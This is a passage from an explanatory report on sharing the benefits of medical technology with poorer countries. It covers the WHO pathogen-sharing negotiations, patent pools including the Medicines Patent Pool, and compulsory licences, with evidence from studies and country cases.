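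Enforcement depends most on when a company's obligation begins. Suppose a laboratory in Uganda publishes the sequence of a new virus, and a company designs a vaccine from it the same week. If the company must sign a contract before it can download the sequence, WHO has a claim from the first day. If the obligation begins only when the company asks for a physical sample, it may never begin, because the company can design the vaccine from the sequence alone.

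Negotiators also disagree over who writes the contracts. Some want the annex to include complete standard contracts that a manufacturer can only accept or refuse. Others want it to set binding minimum requirements and leave WHO to negotiate the details with each company. According to Buder, more than 80 countries, mainly African and other developing ones, had proposed concrete drafts by December 2025. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that contracts were still the main topic when talks resumed in September 2026, and that almost every regional group that spoke raised them.

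Individual negotiation would let WHO adapt the terms to each company, from a small test maker to a large vaccine manufacturer. But WHO would have to bargain with dozens of companies after countries had already promised to share their viruses, so it would have less to offer. Standard contracts would avoid this, though some manufacturers might refuse them and stay outside the system.

*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan 2026, for Third World Network) describes growing agreement at the September talks that a country that discovers a dangerous pathogen would assess the risk, notify WHO and release samples and sequences through designated bodies. Each sample and sequence would carry a permanent identifier for tracking. Countries did not agree on whether all this would be mandatory. Many richer countries want notification within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen,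 while other governments want to assess the risk first, because a virus in a remote bat colony, for example, may not yet threaten anyone.

### Access or sale

Until now negotiators have relied mainly on access to pathogens to make companies sign contracts with WHO. James Love of Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), an American nonprofit, thinks this gives negotiators too little power. In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (2026), he proposes that governments enforce the obligation where companies register and sell their products. Any manufacturer that wanted to sell a vaccine, drug or test for the pandemic in a member country would first have to show a binding contract with WHO, even if it had never used the shared samples or data.

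His first reason is that companies can often get pathogens elsewhere. The virus that causes COVID-19 spread so widely that researchers could get samples almost anywhere, and many countries have already agreed to share pathogens outside the planned system. He also worries that permits and tracking would slow research, because scientists in an outbreak need to quickly combine sequences with clinical, animal and environmental data.

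The third reason is that data is hard to trace through AI models. Love considers it technically intractable to prove that one country's sequence led to a vaccine that a model designed. A permanent identifier would help while people exchange the sequence, but not after a model has learned from it. If the obligation depends on the sale, nobody has to prove that link.

Point-of-sale enforcement also reaches companies from countries outside the treaty. The United States left WHO in January 2026, but an American manufacturer would still need European approval to sell in Europe. Love's proposal is also short. KEI's *De-linking equitable sharing of Pandemic production obligations* sets out an earlier version in two paragraphs and 160 words. That version would apply only to products for the pathogen in question, so a company that sold an old arthritis drug as a pandemic treatment would owe nothing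 on its arthritis sales.

For international emergencies short of a pandemic, Love would also require a contract, but it would give WHO options to obtain products instead of a fixed share.

Some international lawyers also want to separate access from benefits, but their reason is that they think need should decide who gets treatment. When countries in effect trade their viruses for medicine, a poor country with no outbreak of its own has nothing to trade, however many vaccines it needs. These lawyers favour free access to pathogens for scientists and a separate duty to distribute medical products fairly.

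Supporters of the link doubt that such a duty would be honoured in an emergency. By March 2021, rich countries with about 16 percent of the world's people had ordered some 70 percent of that year's COVID-19 vaccines. A country that must hand over its pathogens unconditionally also loses the chance to bargain with them. Indonesia got a better arrangement for flu vaccines after it withheld samples.

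*Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System* (Munoz Tellez and Syam, 2026), a brief for the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, also relies on the text of the agreement, which puts pathogen sharing and benefit sharing on an equal footing. It argues that the annex can't oblige countries to share pathogens while letting users choose whether to join. It calls for contracts that bind everyone who handles the material, and for a minimum number of manufacturers to join before any country has to share. This would protect countries from sharing for nothing, but it could delay the whole system if companies refused to join.

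Many developing countries also want benefits during smaller outbreaks. One of their delegates told Ramakrishnan that they could not accept a duty to share pathogens while richer countries rejected access contracts and early benefits.

The two approaches can work together. Love would let WHO keep contracts for access to samples and data, and use them to set other conditions such as patent limits or yearly payments. Only the promise to supply vaccines and treatments would no longer depend on those contracts.

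It is unclear whether governments would refuse to approve a vaccine in the middle of a pandemic. Suppose a company can make a billion doses and sell them for $15 each. Donating 100 million and selling another 100 million to WHO at $5 each would cost it $2.5 billion in revenue. A country that buys $100 million worth of vaccine couldn't make this worthwhile for the company by threatening to withhold approval. The European Union, with 450 million people, could threaten to block $6.75 billion in sales at one dose per person, but if vaccines were scarce, the company could sell those doses elsewhere while Europeans went without.

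Love accepts that governments could ignore the rule, and that some put national security first during COVID-19. He expects it to work if enough countries apply it and donors also refuse to buy from manufacturers without a contract. Governments could make the threat more credible by asking companies to sign before an emergency, when refusing approval would cause few deaths. But the countries with the largest markets would still do most of the enforcement, often against their own manufacturers. Countries that had already shared their viruses would have to trust them to do it.

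## Patent pools and voluntary licences

Owners sometimes license a technology without a treaty or a court forcing them to. The gains then reach poorer countries as lower prices, so nobody has to collect money from an unwilling company abroad. But the owners choose what to license and where, and they usually keep their most profitable markets for themselves.

### Counting the licences

Suppose five companies own patents on parts of a drug combination, and eight manufacturers of generic drugs want to produce it. Each manufacturer needs a licence from each owner, or 40 licences in total. If the owners put their patents into a pool, each owner and each manufacturer signs one agreement with the pool, or 13 in total. If each contract costs $50,000 in legal fees, the total falls from $2 million to $650,000. In general, m manufacturers and n owners need m × n licences without a pool and m + n agreements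 with one.

A patent pool doesn't reduce the number of contracts if there is only one patent owner. Eight manufacturers would need eight licences without a pool, while a pool would need nine contracts, one with the owner and one with each manufacturer. The pool could still help by writing one standard contract, or by getting better terms than a small manufacturer could.

### Complements and substitutes

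Patents are complementary if a manufacturer needs all of them, and substitutes if any one of them would do. Pooling complementary patents can both lower prices and raise the owners' income.

Suppose a drug costs almost nothing to make, so competing manufacturers charge only enough to cover the patent royalties. At a price of zero, 120,000 people would buy it, and each dollar added to the price reduces that number by 1,000. If two patent owners set their royalties separately, each does best by charging $40. The drug then costs $80, 40,000 people buy it, and each owner earns $1.6 million. Neither owner considers how its royalty reduces the other's sales. A pool charging a single royalty of $60 would reach 60,000 people and earn each owner $1.8 million.

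A pool designed to widen access could charge even less. Versaevel, Billette de Villemeur and Dequiedt (2026) model a pool that sets the lowest royalty at which every owner still earns as much as it would by licensing alone. In the example, that royalty is $40, which gives 80,000 people the drug, twice as many as under separate licensing, and still earns each owner $1.6 million. With five owners, separate royalties would add up to $100 and only 20,000 people would buy the drug, while the pool could charge $20 and reach 100,000. In the model, buyers' gains also rise more than proportionally with the number of patents and owners.

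Pooling substitutes has the opposite effect. If the two owners each had a different drug for the same disease, competition would push both royalties towards zero and nearly all 120,000 people could buy one. If a pool charged $60 for either drug, half of them could not afford it.

Pools can also slow innovation. Sewing-machine companies formed the first American patent pool in 1856 and dissolved it in 1877. Ryan Lampe and Petra Moser found that its members patented less while it existed, and that the speed of sewing machines improved more slowly, picking up again only after the pool ended. In a later study of 20 American industries in the 1930s, when the government tolerated pools, they found that patenting fell by about 14 percent after a pool formed. The decline came mainly from fields in which competitors had pooled patents on substitute technologies.

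One reason may be that some pools require members to license their future inventions to the pool. A company then gains less from inventing something, because its rivals can use it too. Written Description's *Lucy Xiaolu Wang on the Medicines Patent Pool* (2019), a post on a patent law blog, contrasts this evidence with work by Rob Merges and Mike Mattioli, who found enormous savings from two high-tech pools. The historical pools also served their own members, who competed with one another in the same market. A pool that licenses outsiders to sell in countries where the patent owners barely operate gives those owners much less reason to stop inventing.

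### The Medicines Patent Pool

James Love, who wants governments to enforce pandemic benefit sharing at the point of sale, proposed a patent pool for HIV drugs at the 2002 International AIDS Conference. According to *Driving a decade of change*, he had studied the American aircraft patent pool of 1917. In 2010 Unitaid, a health funding body partly financed by a levy on airline tickets, set up the Medicines Patent Pool (MPP).

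The MPP lists the drugs that poorer countries most need and asks the patent owners for licences. Once it has a licence, it invites generic manufacturers to apply, checks that they can meet quality standards and gives each a standard sublicence. The sublicences are non-exclusive, so manufacturers compete on price. The MPP also publishes the full text of its licences, which is unusual in the drug industry.

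Despite its name, the MPP has worked mostly as a clearinghouse. It gathers patents on separate drugs across many countries, so the argument about complementary patents hardly applies to it. Versaevel and colleagues expect this to change as it moves into mRNA vaccines and drugs made from living cells, because several companies and universities often own the patents on a single product of this kind.

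Manufacturers usually pay little or nothing for an MPP licence. Galasso and Schankerman (2020), in *Licensing Life-Saving Drugs for Developing Countries*, found that more than 60 percent of MPP licences were royalty-free. In about 30 percent, the manufacturer paid the patent owner a royalty, typically 5 percent of net sales. In the rest, the MPP collected the royalty and passed it to community HIV organisations in the country of sale.

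The licences leave out many middle-income countries. Mermelstein and Stevens (2021), in *TRIPS to Where?*, report that they usually cover 90 to 100 countries, including all of sub-Saharan Africa. They often exclude Thailand and Malaysia, regardless of medical need. Drug companies see countries like Brazil and China as large commercial markets, and they often use the World Bank's income categories to decide which countries to include. Galasso and Schankerman found that, among countries within $500 of the threshold between lower-middle and upper-middle income, licences covered 56 percent of the possible combinations of drug and country below the threshold and 18 percent above it. A country can therefore lose access to cheap versions of the next drug after a small rise in average income.

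By the end of 2025, 22 patent owners had licensed 44 products through the Medicines Patent Pool (MPP). Its licensees had supplied 62.14 billion doses to 148 countries, and an estimated 26 million people were taking HIV treatments based on dolutegravir, a drug that ViiV Healthcare licensed in 2014. Patients would have got some of these medicines anyway, so the MPP's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives two sets of estimates. One assumes that patients would otherwise have had no access to the products, and the other models what would have happened without the licences.

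| 2010 to 2025 | If patients would otherwise have gone without | Compared with a world without the licences |
|---|---|---|
| Years of treatment for one patient | 167.95 million | 6.7 million |
| Deaths averted | 2.2 million | 62,000 |
| HIV treatment failures averted | 21 million | 540,000 |

The second column better measures what the MPP achieved. Its figures are about 3 or 4 percent of those in the first, but they still amount to 62,000 lives and $2.6 billion saved by an organisation with fewer than 50 staff. The MPP produced both sets of estimates.

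### What independent studies found

Galasso and Schankerman studied the effect on licensing with data on 173 drug products in 129 countries from 2005 to 2018. They compared drugs that entered the pool for a given country with drugs and countries that stayed outside it. When a drug entered the pool for a country, the chance that at least one generic manufacturer had a licence rose from 11 percent to 84 percent.

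The Medicines Patent Pool (MPP) might have picked drugs that manufacturers wanted to license anyway. To test this, Galasso and Schankerman looked only at the 83 products that the MPP had tried to include in 2010. Fewer than four in ten entered the pool, and the rest served as a comparison group. The estimated increase in the chance of a licence was almost as large as before they narrowed the sample. It was largest in small countries outside sub-Saharan Africa, which attract few separate deals.

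The effect on sales was much smaller, with the chance that a drug was launched under licence in a given country rising from 7 percent to 10 percent. Without the pool, a manufacturer usually pays for a licence only where it plans to sell, and 62 percent of licensed drug–country combinations led to a launch (0.11 × 0.62 ≈ 0.07). An MPP licence covers around a hundred countries at once, including many where the manufacturer has no plans to sell, and only 12 percent of licensed combinations led to a launch (0.84 × 0.12 ≈ 0.10).

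Patients could be worse off at first, because patent owners sold less in a country once the pool covered it and generic manufacturers took years to set up production and get approval. In the first four years, the chance that anyone sold the drug fell by about five percentage points. After that, the volume sold was 61 percent higher than it would otherwise have been, while total spending barely changed, which implies that prices fell by nearly 40 percent. In the version published in 2024, Galasso and Schankerman again conclude that the pool raised sales, but by much less than it raised licensing.

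In *Global Drug Diffusion and Innovation with the Medicines Patent Pool*, Wang (2019) studied HIV drug purchases for more than 100 countries. Wang used the different dates at which drugs entered the pool to separate its effect from other trends. Adding a drug to the pool raised the share of generics in a country's purchases by about seven percentage points. The effect was stronger where the drug was patented, as one would expect if the licences caused it.

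Wang also looked for the harm to innovation that Lampe and Moser had found, and saw none. Companies outside the pool ran more clinical trials of combinations that included pooled drugs, while member companies moved some of their research to new compounds. The overall increase in research was weak, according to UMass Amherst, Wang's university. An early version of the study estimated that buyers gained $700 million to $1.4 billion in the pool's first seven years, at least 21 times its running costs of $33 million. *Projected savings through public health voluntary licences of HIV drugs* (Juneja, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) estimated a higher ratio, 43 to 1, for the period to 2028, but MPP staff helped to write it.

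Galasso and Schankerman estimated the gain at only $27 million for 2010 to 2018, slightly more than the $23 million that the MPP spent from 2010 to 2015. They consider their estimate an extreme lower bound. Their sales data covered 32 countries, mostly middle-income ones outside sub-Saharan Africa, so the estimate misses the region where the pool's drugs matter most. Studies of donor purchases have nearly the opposite problem, because those purchases are concentrated in Africa.

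These studies don't show what would happen if licences covered countries like Brazil. Patent owners would lose much more there, and might refuse to license at all. The results may also be specific to HIV, where international donors buy drugs in bulk for poor countries, so manufacturers can count on large orders. Cancer drugs don't have such a buyer. Novartis licensed nilotinib, a leukaemia drug, through the MPP in 2022, the first such licence for a patented cancer medicine. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had supplied three countries with enough for about 800 patients for a year.

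### COVID-19 and the limits of a patent licence

In May 2020 the World Health Organization launched the COVID-19 Technology Access Pool, which asked companies to share patents, data and manufacturing know-how. None of the leading vaccine makers joined. In August 2023, after the emergency had ended, the pool announced licences from Spain's national research council, the University of Chile and Medigen, a Taiwanese vaccine company. The South Korean company SD Biosensor licensed its rapid-test technology in January 2024. A Nigerian manufacturer, Codix Bio, is now learning to use that technology for malaria and HIV tests.

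Companies were readier to share COVID-19 pills than vaccines. In 2021 Merck and Pfizer each licensed their pill through the Medicines Patent Pool for about a hundred countries. An experienced generic manufacturer can usually work out how to make a pill once it has permission. Vaccines depend much more on trade secrets, and The Conversation notes that licensees often need manufacturing details that patents do not contain. A vaccine maker that shared those details would also be training a competitor for its other products, and in 2021 it could sell every dose it made to rich countries.

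The mRNA hub in South Africa shows that a patent licence can leave manufacturers without the process they need to make a product. WHO and its partners set up the hub in 2021 around Afrigen, a biotechnology company in Cape Town, to teach manufacturers in poorer countries how to make mRNA vaccines. Moderna had already promised not to enforce its COVID-19 vaccine patents during the pandemic, but it did not share its manufacturing process with the hub. Afrigen's scientists had to develop their own, starting from the published sequence of Moderna's vaccine, and they made their first small batches in early 2022.

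Passing on the method also took years. By the end of 2025, 13 manufacturers had received training, and three of them, in South Africa, Argentina and India, had completed the transfer and made their first batches. The second phase, which began in October 2025, aims to give the manufacturers products they can sell between pandemics, because a factory with nothing to sell would lose its staff. The MPP expects the manufacturers to need outside funding until 2030. The hub's advantage is that its partners can use the method for other diseases, and no company can withdraw what they have learned.

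### Lenacapavir

Lenacapavir, an injection that prevents HIV infection, is given twice a year. Its American maker, Gilead, licensed it directly to six generic manufacturers on 2 October 2024, without using the pool. The licences cover 120 countries and were signed eight months before American regulators approved the drug for prevention. Makhana Mornings' *Dr Reddy's lenacapavir* (2026), a post on an Indian business blog, describes them as non-exclusive and royalty-free. Using the pool would have required seven contracts instead of six, one between Gilead and the pool and one between the pool and each manufacturer.

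On 2 November 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration tentatively approved the first generic version of injectable lenacapavir, made by the Indian company Dr. Reddy's. Tentative approval means that the product meets American standards, although patents still keep it off the American market. It came just 16 months after the original was approved, according to Unitaid's *U.S. FDA approves first generic injectable lenacapavir for HIV prevention* (2026). Another Indian licensee, Hetero, started shipping its version to three African countries later in November, according to Business Standard's *Hetero begins shipments of generic HIV prevention drug to 3 African nations* (2026). Wider supply should follow in 2027.

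Dr. Reddy's has agreed to a price of $40 per person per year, while Gilead's American list price is more than $28,000. The low price depended on outside support as well as the licence. Unitaid, a South African research institute and the Clinton Health Access Initiative gave Dr. Reddy's money and technical help, and in return the company committed to the price more than a year before approval.

ViiV licensed its long-acting HIV injection, cabotegravir, through the Medicines Patent Pool in July 2022, but lenacapavir, licensed without the pool, became the first long-acting HIV prevention injection with an approved generic. Lenacapavir shows that a single willing owner can spread a drug widely without a pool. The comparison does not show that the pool slowed cabotegravir down, since the two drugs differ and Dr. Reddy's had unusual help.

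Gilead's licences have the same geographical gap as the pool's. They leave out Brazil, Argentina, Mexico and Peru, although people in all four took part in trials of the drug. In the countries the licences cover, people starting the injections must also take lenacapavir tablets on the first two days. *Lenacapavir* (2026), from the cheaper-medicines campaign Make Medicines Affordable, warns that a lack of tablets could undermine the generic rollout.

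### When owners join willingly

Mermelstein and Stevens point out that electronics companies join pools because they need one another's patents for their own products. A drug company gets no such benefit from the Medicines Patent Pool. By 2017 only four of the nine companies that sold branded HIV drugs had joined.

Companies that join a patent pool give up little. The owner of an HIV drug typically sells almost nothing in Malawi, where few patients could pay its price, so it loses hardly any sales by licensing the drug there. A separate contract might not earn enough to cover the lawyers' fees, whereas the pool does most of the paperwork. The Medicines Patent Pool (2024) also tells companies that licensing can bring them commercial returns.

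Reputation is another motive, but perhaps a weaker one. In a 2022 presentation, Galasso and Schankerman reasoned that companies would sign more direct licences in poorer countries if they wanted good publicity, and in richer countries if they wanted royalties. Among countries with similar numbers of people with HIV, they found more direct licences in the richer ones. Companies may also prefer a licence on their own terms to one that a government imposes. Critics cited by Mermelstein and Stevens worry that voluntary licences make governments less willing to impose compulsory ones.

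Owners are much less willing to share a technology if they can sell it at a high price or if its value lies in secrets, as it may with AI models. Their reluctance to share high-priced drugs does most harm to patients in countries like Brazil and Thailand, where average incomes are high enough to attract drug companies but many people cannot afford the prices. Both countries have at times licensed an HIV drug without the owner's consent.

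## Compulsory licences

Thailand and Brazil could override those patents because World Trade Organization (WTO) rules allow it. Before TRIPS, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property, took effect in 1995, about 40 countries granted no patents on medicines. TRIPS obliged nearly all WTO members to grant them.

### What the rules allow

Article 31 of TRIPS sets conditions for issuing a compulsory licence but lets each government decide its reasons for issuing one. Weber and Mills (2010) list the conditions in *A one-time-only combination*. The government must judge each application individually. The applicant must first have spent a reasonable time trying to get a licence from the patent owner on commercial terms. The compulsory licence must have a limited scope and duration, leave the owner free to keep selling, and mainly supply the domestic market. The owner is entitled to "adequate remuneration",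 which TRIPS does not define, and can ask a court to review the decision.

A country can issue a compulsory licence without an emergency. An emergency only removes the duty to negotiate with the patent holder first, and so does public non-commercial use, such as a health ministry buying drugs for state hospitals.

In the late 1990s governments that tried to use these rules met strong resistance. Drug companies sued South Africa in 1998 over a law meant to make medicines cheaper, and the United States filed a WTO complaint against Brazil. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, the American government threatened to override Bayer's patent on the antibiotic ciprofloxacin. This made its objections to other countries' licences hard to defend.

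That November the WTO's members adopted the Doha Declaration, which affirmed that TRIPS "does not and should not prevent members from" protecting public health. It confirmed that each government may choose its own grounds for a licence and decide what counts as an emergency. It also let the least developed countries put off granting or enforcing drug patents, a delay that now runs until 2033. Article 31 tied production to the domestic market, and ministers could not agree on how a country without drug factories could use a licence, so they left that problem for later.

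A health ministry first checks whether anyone holds a patent on the drug in its country. It then asks the owner for a better price or a licence, unless it can skip that step. The government then issues a compulsory licence that names the drug, the permitted users, the period and the royalty. Somebody still has to make or import the drug, and the medicines regulator has to approve it. Some countries bar their regulator, for several years, from relying on the original maker's trial data, so a manufacturer could have permission to use the patent but be unable to sell the drug. Dunn, ’t Hoen and colleagues (2026), in *TRIPS flexibilities help change policy and practice to increase access to medicines*, advise governments to waive that rule whenever they issue a compulsory licence.

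### How often governments have used them

Three studies have counted compulsory licences for medicines, including cases in which someone only proposed or requested one.

| | Period | Cases | Licences issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beall and Kuhn | 1995 to June 2011 | 24 | 12 |
| ‘t Hoen and colleagues | 2001 to 2016 | 100 | 81 |
| Dunn and colleagues | 2001 to 2024 | 149 | 91 |

The counts differ mainly because the researchers looked in different places. Beall and Kuhn (2012), in *Trends in Compulsory Licensing of Pharmaceuticals Since the Doha Declaration*, searched news archives for government-backed cases and counted some licences on several drugs as one case. They found cases in 17 countries, two-thirds of them about HIV, and concluded that the Doha Declaration would probably have a negligible long-term effect. The larger count comes from ‘t Hoen, Veraldi and colleagues (2018), in *Medicine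 procurement and the use of flexibilities*, who also had unpublished letters from purchasing agencies. Many licences were routine paperwork assuring suppliers of generic HIV drugs that nobody could sue them. Newspapers had no reason to report these, so the earlier count gave too much weight to disputes.

In Dunn and colleagues' extension of the same database, 23 of the 49 cases that ended without a licence did so because the patent owner offered a lower price, a voluntary licence or a donation. Brazil appears five times in Beall and Kuhn's list, and in four of those cases it got a discount without issuing a licence.

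Governments have since become more reluctant to issue licences. They did so in about 70 percent of cases from 2001 to 2016, but in only 12 of the 36 since 2017, although some recent cases are still pending. High-income countries' share of cases rose from 15 percent between 2005 and 2014 to 54 percent in the following decade. The later cases in these countries often arose because patients' groups wanted expensive drugs for cancer or rare diseases.

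The poorest countries rarely appear in these lists, partly because they seldom need a licence. They can decline to enforce drug patents, and companies often don't apply for patents there. Research cited by Beall and Kuhn found that in the early 2000s, patents covered only 1.4 percent of the possible pairings of an essential drug with a developing country, though HIV drugs were an important exception.

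### Thailand, Brazil and Colombia

In August 2006 the American company Abbott offered Thailand its HIV drug Kaletra for $2,200 per patient per year. The Thai government found this too expensive and announced a compulsory licence in January 2007. A month later an Indian manufacturer offered a generic version for $1,333, and Abbott responded by offering Kaletra for $1,000. In May the Clinton Foundation arranged a joint purchase for 65 countries at $676. The doctoral thesis *What is the international landscape of essential medicine patent protection* (Beall, 2017) uses this sequence to show that a licence works best alongside other ways of bargaining.

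Thailand issued compulsory licences for three cancer drugs in 2008 and bought generic versions from India. *Financing Strategies to Facilitate Access to High-Cost Anticancer Drugs*, a systematic review, reports savings of more than $140 million over five years.

Abbott refused to launch several newer drugs in Thailand, and the United States put the country on its Priority Watch List of countries whose intellectual property policies it objects to. The cancer licences saved about $28 million a year, while Thailand was selling the United States more than $20 billion of goods a year. If a trade dispute had cut those sales by only 1 percent, Thai exporters would have lost $200 million, about seven times the annual saving. The risk of such a loss can deter a government even if no sanction is imposed.

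Brazil issued a compulsory licence for Merck's HIV drug efavirenz in May 2007, after the company offered a 30 percent discount. Merck was charging $1.59 a pill, and Brazil could import an Indian generic for about 45 cents. The government estimated at the time that it would save about $30 million a year. Brazil also wanted to make the drug itself, but its state laboratory did not deliver any until 2009 because it had to work out a manufacturing process on its own. Imports made the licence useful in the meantime.

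Colombia has both given way to pressure and resisted it. In June 2015, while Colombia was considering a compulsory licence for the leukaemia drug imatinib, a manager at Novartis, the patent owner, asked American officials to have the US embassy discourage the health ministry from issuing it. KEI obtained the email through a freedom of information request. US officials later threatened to withdraw money for Colombia's peace process, according to 't Hoen and colleagues. Colombia never issued the licence, though it did get a lower price.

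Colombia went further with dolutegravir, the HIV drug that ViiV had licensed through the Medicines Patent Pool for poorer countries. The government declared access to the drug a matter of public interest in October 2023 and issued a compulsory licence the following April, its first for any medicine. The price fell 97 percent, from 410,000 pesos to 14,000, according to Silva Carvajal, Pínzon Zakzuk and colleagues (2026) in *Implementation of the First Compulsory Licence in Colombia for a Medicine*. Most of them work for IFARMA, a foundation that has defended the licence against lawsuits, so they are not neutral, but their price figures are easy to check.

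The licence made it legal for Colombia to buy the generic, which it got at a low price through a joint purchasing fund run by the Pan American Health Organization. The Medicines Patent Pool also helped, because its agreements allow generic manufacturers to supply a country the agreements otherwise exclude once that country has issued a compulsory licence.

### Were the prices good?

A compulsory licence usually lowers a price, but a country might have got an equally low price another way. *Compulsory licensing often did not produce lower prices for antiretrovirals* (Beall, Kuhn and Attaran, 2015) compared 30 cases of compulsory licences for HIV drugs with 673 purchases through international channels such as UNICEF and the Global Fund, which finances treatment in poorer countries. It matched each case with purchases of the same drug, at the same strength and in the same year, by countries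 at a similar level of development.

In 19 of the 30 cases, the licensed drug cost more than peer countries paid when they bought internationally, and in the median case it cost 48 percent more. Countries that used their licence to manufacture the drug locally paid 83 percent more than their peers, while those that imported generics paid 10 percent less. The median saving on the pre-licence price was 71 percent, against 79 percent for countries that bought internationally.

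This makes local production look like a poor way to treat more patients, although a government may accept the extra cost to build up an industry. The comparison is less fair to licences in general, because many of the peer countries had no patent on the drug and could buy Indian generics without permission. When Beall and colleagues included only peers where the drug was patented, the licensed drug was 17 percent cheaper in the median case.

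A newer study, *The Effects of Compulsory Licensing* (Martin‐Bassols, Serra‐Burriel and Vokinger, 2026), followed prices over time for HIV drugs under 39 licences in 11 countries, comparing each with drugs in countries that had not licensed them. Prices fell by 0.19 of a standard deviation, a measure of how much prices normally vary, and sales rose by 0.21. Both effects are modest and only just statistically significant. Thailand issued 20 of the 39 licences, and without it the rise in sales halves and could be due to chance. The data cover ordinary retail and hospital sales, so they miss many of the bulk purchases through which governments and donors supply most HIV patients in poorer countries.

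Compulsory licences account for very little of the generic HIV medicine that donors track. Beall's thesis examined about 716 million doses of generics that developing countries bought while a patent was in force. Voluntary licences could explain 79 percent of these doses, and compulsory licences a quarter of 1 percent. The share for compulsory licences would probably be higher if the data included all purchases by countries like Brazil, which pay for their own treatment programmes.

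### One shipment to Rwanda

In August 2003 the WTO settled how a country without drug factories could use a compulsory licence. The importing country tells the WTO which drug it needs and how much, and states that it cannot make the drug itself. If the drug is patented there, the country also issues a compulsory licence. The exporting country then issues its own licence for the amount requested. The manufacturer must mark the pills to prevent secret resale in rich countries, and the patent owner gets a royalty from the exporting side. This procedure later became a permanent part of TRIPS, as Article 31bis, but countries have completed it only once.

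Canada passed a law to use the procedure in May 2004 and added conditions of its own. A drug had to be on an official list, which the cabinet could extend. Canada's health department had to approve the generic version, even though it was only for export. The manufacturer had to name the importing country and the maximum quantity, then spend 30 days trying to get a voluntary licence. The compulsory licence lasted two years, and the manufacturer could renew it only to finish filling an order.

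In December 2004 the Canadian company Apotex agreed to make a pill combining three HIV drugs. The cabinet added it to the list nine months later, and the health department approved it in mid-2006. For the next year no country would ask for it. The aid organisation Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) approached several governments, which said they feared pressure from drug companies and the World Bank if they identified themselves. The Clinton Foundation eventually led Apotex to Rwanda, and Canadian officials drafted a template for Rwanda's request.

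Canada's own account to the WTO, which KEI published as *Canada’s Intervention to TRIPS Council*, gives the dates of the next steps. On 13 July 2007 Apotex asked three patent owners for licences to export 15.6 million tablets, and six days later Rwanda notified the WTO. After talks with the owners failed, Apotex applied for a compulsory licence on 4 September and got it on 19 September. Rwanda's purchasing rules then required it to invite bids from other manufacturers, so Apotex could have held a licence without winning the order. It won the order in May 2008. Apotex shipped the first 6.8 million tablets in September 2008 and another 7.6 million a year later. At two tablets a day, that was enough to treat nearly 20,000 people for one year.

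Canada told the WTO that the licensing procedure had taken just over two months out of three and a half years, and that the system worked well. Kohler, Lexchin and colleagues (2010), in *Canada's Access to Medicines Regime*, divide up the 25 months between approval and the first shipment. Thirteen were spent waiting for a country to come forward and negotiating with patent owners, seven on Rwanda's bidding process, and five on manufacture and shipping. One of the researchers had worked for a law firm that represented Apotex, but their dates largely agree with the government's. Canada attributed the thirteen months to a lack of demand. Kohler and colleagues blame the rule that a company could not start the licensing process until a country had come forward, which gave patent owners and foreign governments a month to put pressure on that country.

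The finances of the order explain why no company tried again. Apotex sold the tablets for 19.5 cents each, so the order brought in about $2.8 million. By 2007 the company had already spent an estimated 3 million Canadian dollars on the project, mostly on ingredients and legal fees. If half of that went on lawyers and paperwork, the transaction costs came to about 10 cents a tablet, more than half the selling price. Spreading those costs over ten orders of the same size under one licence would have reduced them to about a cent a tablet, but the law required a new licence for each order.

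Accounts differ on whether Apotex's price was competitive with Indian generics. The Canadian HIV/AIDS Legal Network calculated a cost of $146 per patient per year, compared with $176 for the cheapest generic whose price was public. Beall and Kuhn write that comparable Indian generics were cheaper. Apotex charged only for its ingredients, so even the $146 price is not evidence that a company could have supplied the drug profitably. Apotex is also privately owned, so it had no outside shareholders to object. A representative of Canada's generic manufacturers told Weber and Mills it was "hard to imagine that any sane generic company" would use the system.

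A bill to simplify the law passed Canada's House of Commons in 2011 but died in the Senate when an election was called. Ten years later, Bolivia asked for COVID-19 vaccines from Biolyse, a small Canadian manufacturer. A Bolivian witness told a parliamentary committee that Biolyse could have made 15 million doses and that the two sides had already negotiated a price (openparliament.ca). The vaccine was not on Canada's list, and the government never added it. South Centre's *Canada's Political Choices Restrain Vaccine Equity* (2021) notes that listing was only the first step of the procedure. Dunn and colleagues found that earlier requests to export imatinib and a flu drug had stopped at the same step.

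Another reason for the low demand was that countries had little need for the export procedure. India did not grant patents on medicines themselves until 2005, so its manufacturers could export HIV drugs without a licence, and Rwanda could buy from them. Countries will need the procedure more as Indian patents come to cover newer drugs.

### The 2022 decision on vaccines

In October 2020 India and South Africa asked the WTO to suspend most intellectual property rights on COVID-19 products, including trade secrets, until the pandemic was under control. The European Union, Britain and Switzerland resisted, and members agreed on something much narrower in June 2022.

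The decision covers only vaccines and only patents. For five years, a developing country may authorise a manufacturer to make a COVID-19 vaccine without first negotiating with the patent owner, and may export any amount to other eligible countries. It can also set a low royalty because the purpose is humanitarian. This removes several of the obstacles that Apotex met, including the separate licence for each order. Members were supposed to decide within six months whether to include treatments and tests, but they never agreed.

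No country is known to have used the decision. Dunn and colleagues' list of export cases, which runs to 2024, ends with Bolivia's failed request of 2021. The simpler rules came in June 2022, about eighteen months after the first vaccines, when the world already had more vaccine than it could use. A manufacturer would also still have lacked the know-how that patents leave out. The episode is therefore weak evidence about whether simpler rules would help.

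### Do such licences harm innovation?

Drug companies argue that they would invest less if they expected governments to license their patents. The $1 billion drug programme with a 13.8 percent chance of earning $8 billion has an expected return of $1.1 billion. If compulsory licences took away 5 percent of the earnings, the expected return would be $1.05 billion and the company would still go ahead. If they took away 10 percent, it would fall to $994 million and the company would stop. Licences in the poorest countries cost a company almost nothing because it sells so little there, but routine licences in rich countries, where most of the recent requests come from, could cost it a great deal.

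Petra Moser and Alessandra Voena (2012) studied how compulsory licensing affected American invention after the United States seized German-owned patents during the First World War and licensed them to American companies. They divided almost 130,000 American chemical patents from 1875 to 1939 into more than 7,000 narrow fields, 336 of which had received licences. They then compared how patenting changed after 1919 in fields with and without licences. American inventors patented about 20 percent more in the licensed fields, and the effect was strongest in the 1930s, after companies had had years to learn the technology.

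That result is about the people who received the licences, whereas the drug companies' argument is about those who lost control of their patents. Joerg Baten, Nicola Bianchi and Moser (2017) therefore compared German inventors' patenting in Germany before and after the war, in fields where the United States had licensed German patents and fields where it had not. They also used the fees that owners paid to keep patents in force, since owners are unlikely to keep paying for worthless patents. German invention rose by nearly 30 percent more in the licensed fields. Competition may be the reason, because a company that has lost its hold on a market has to invent something new to win it back.

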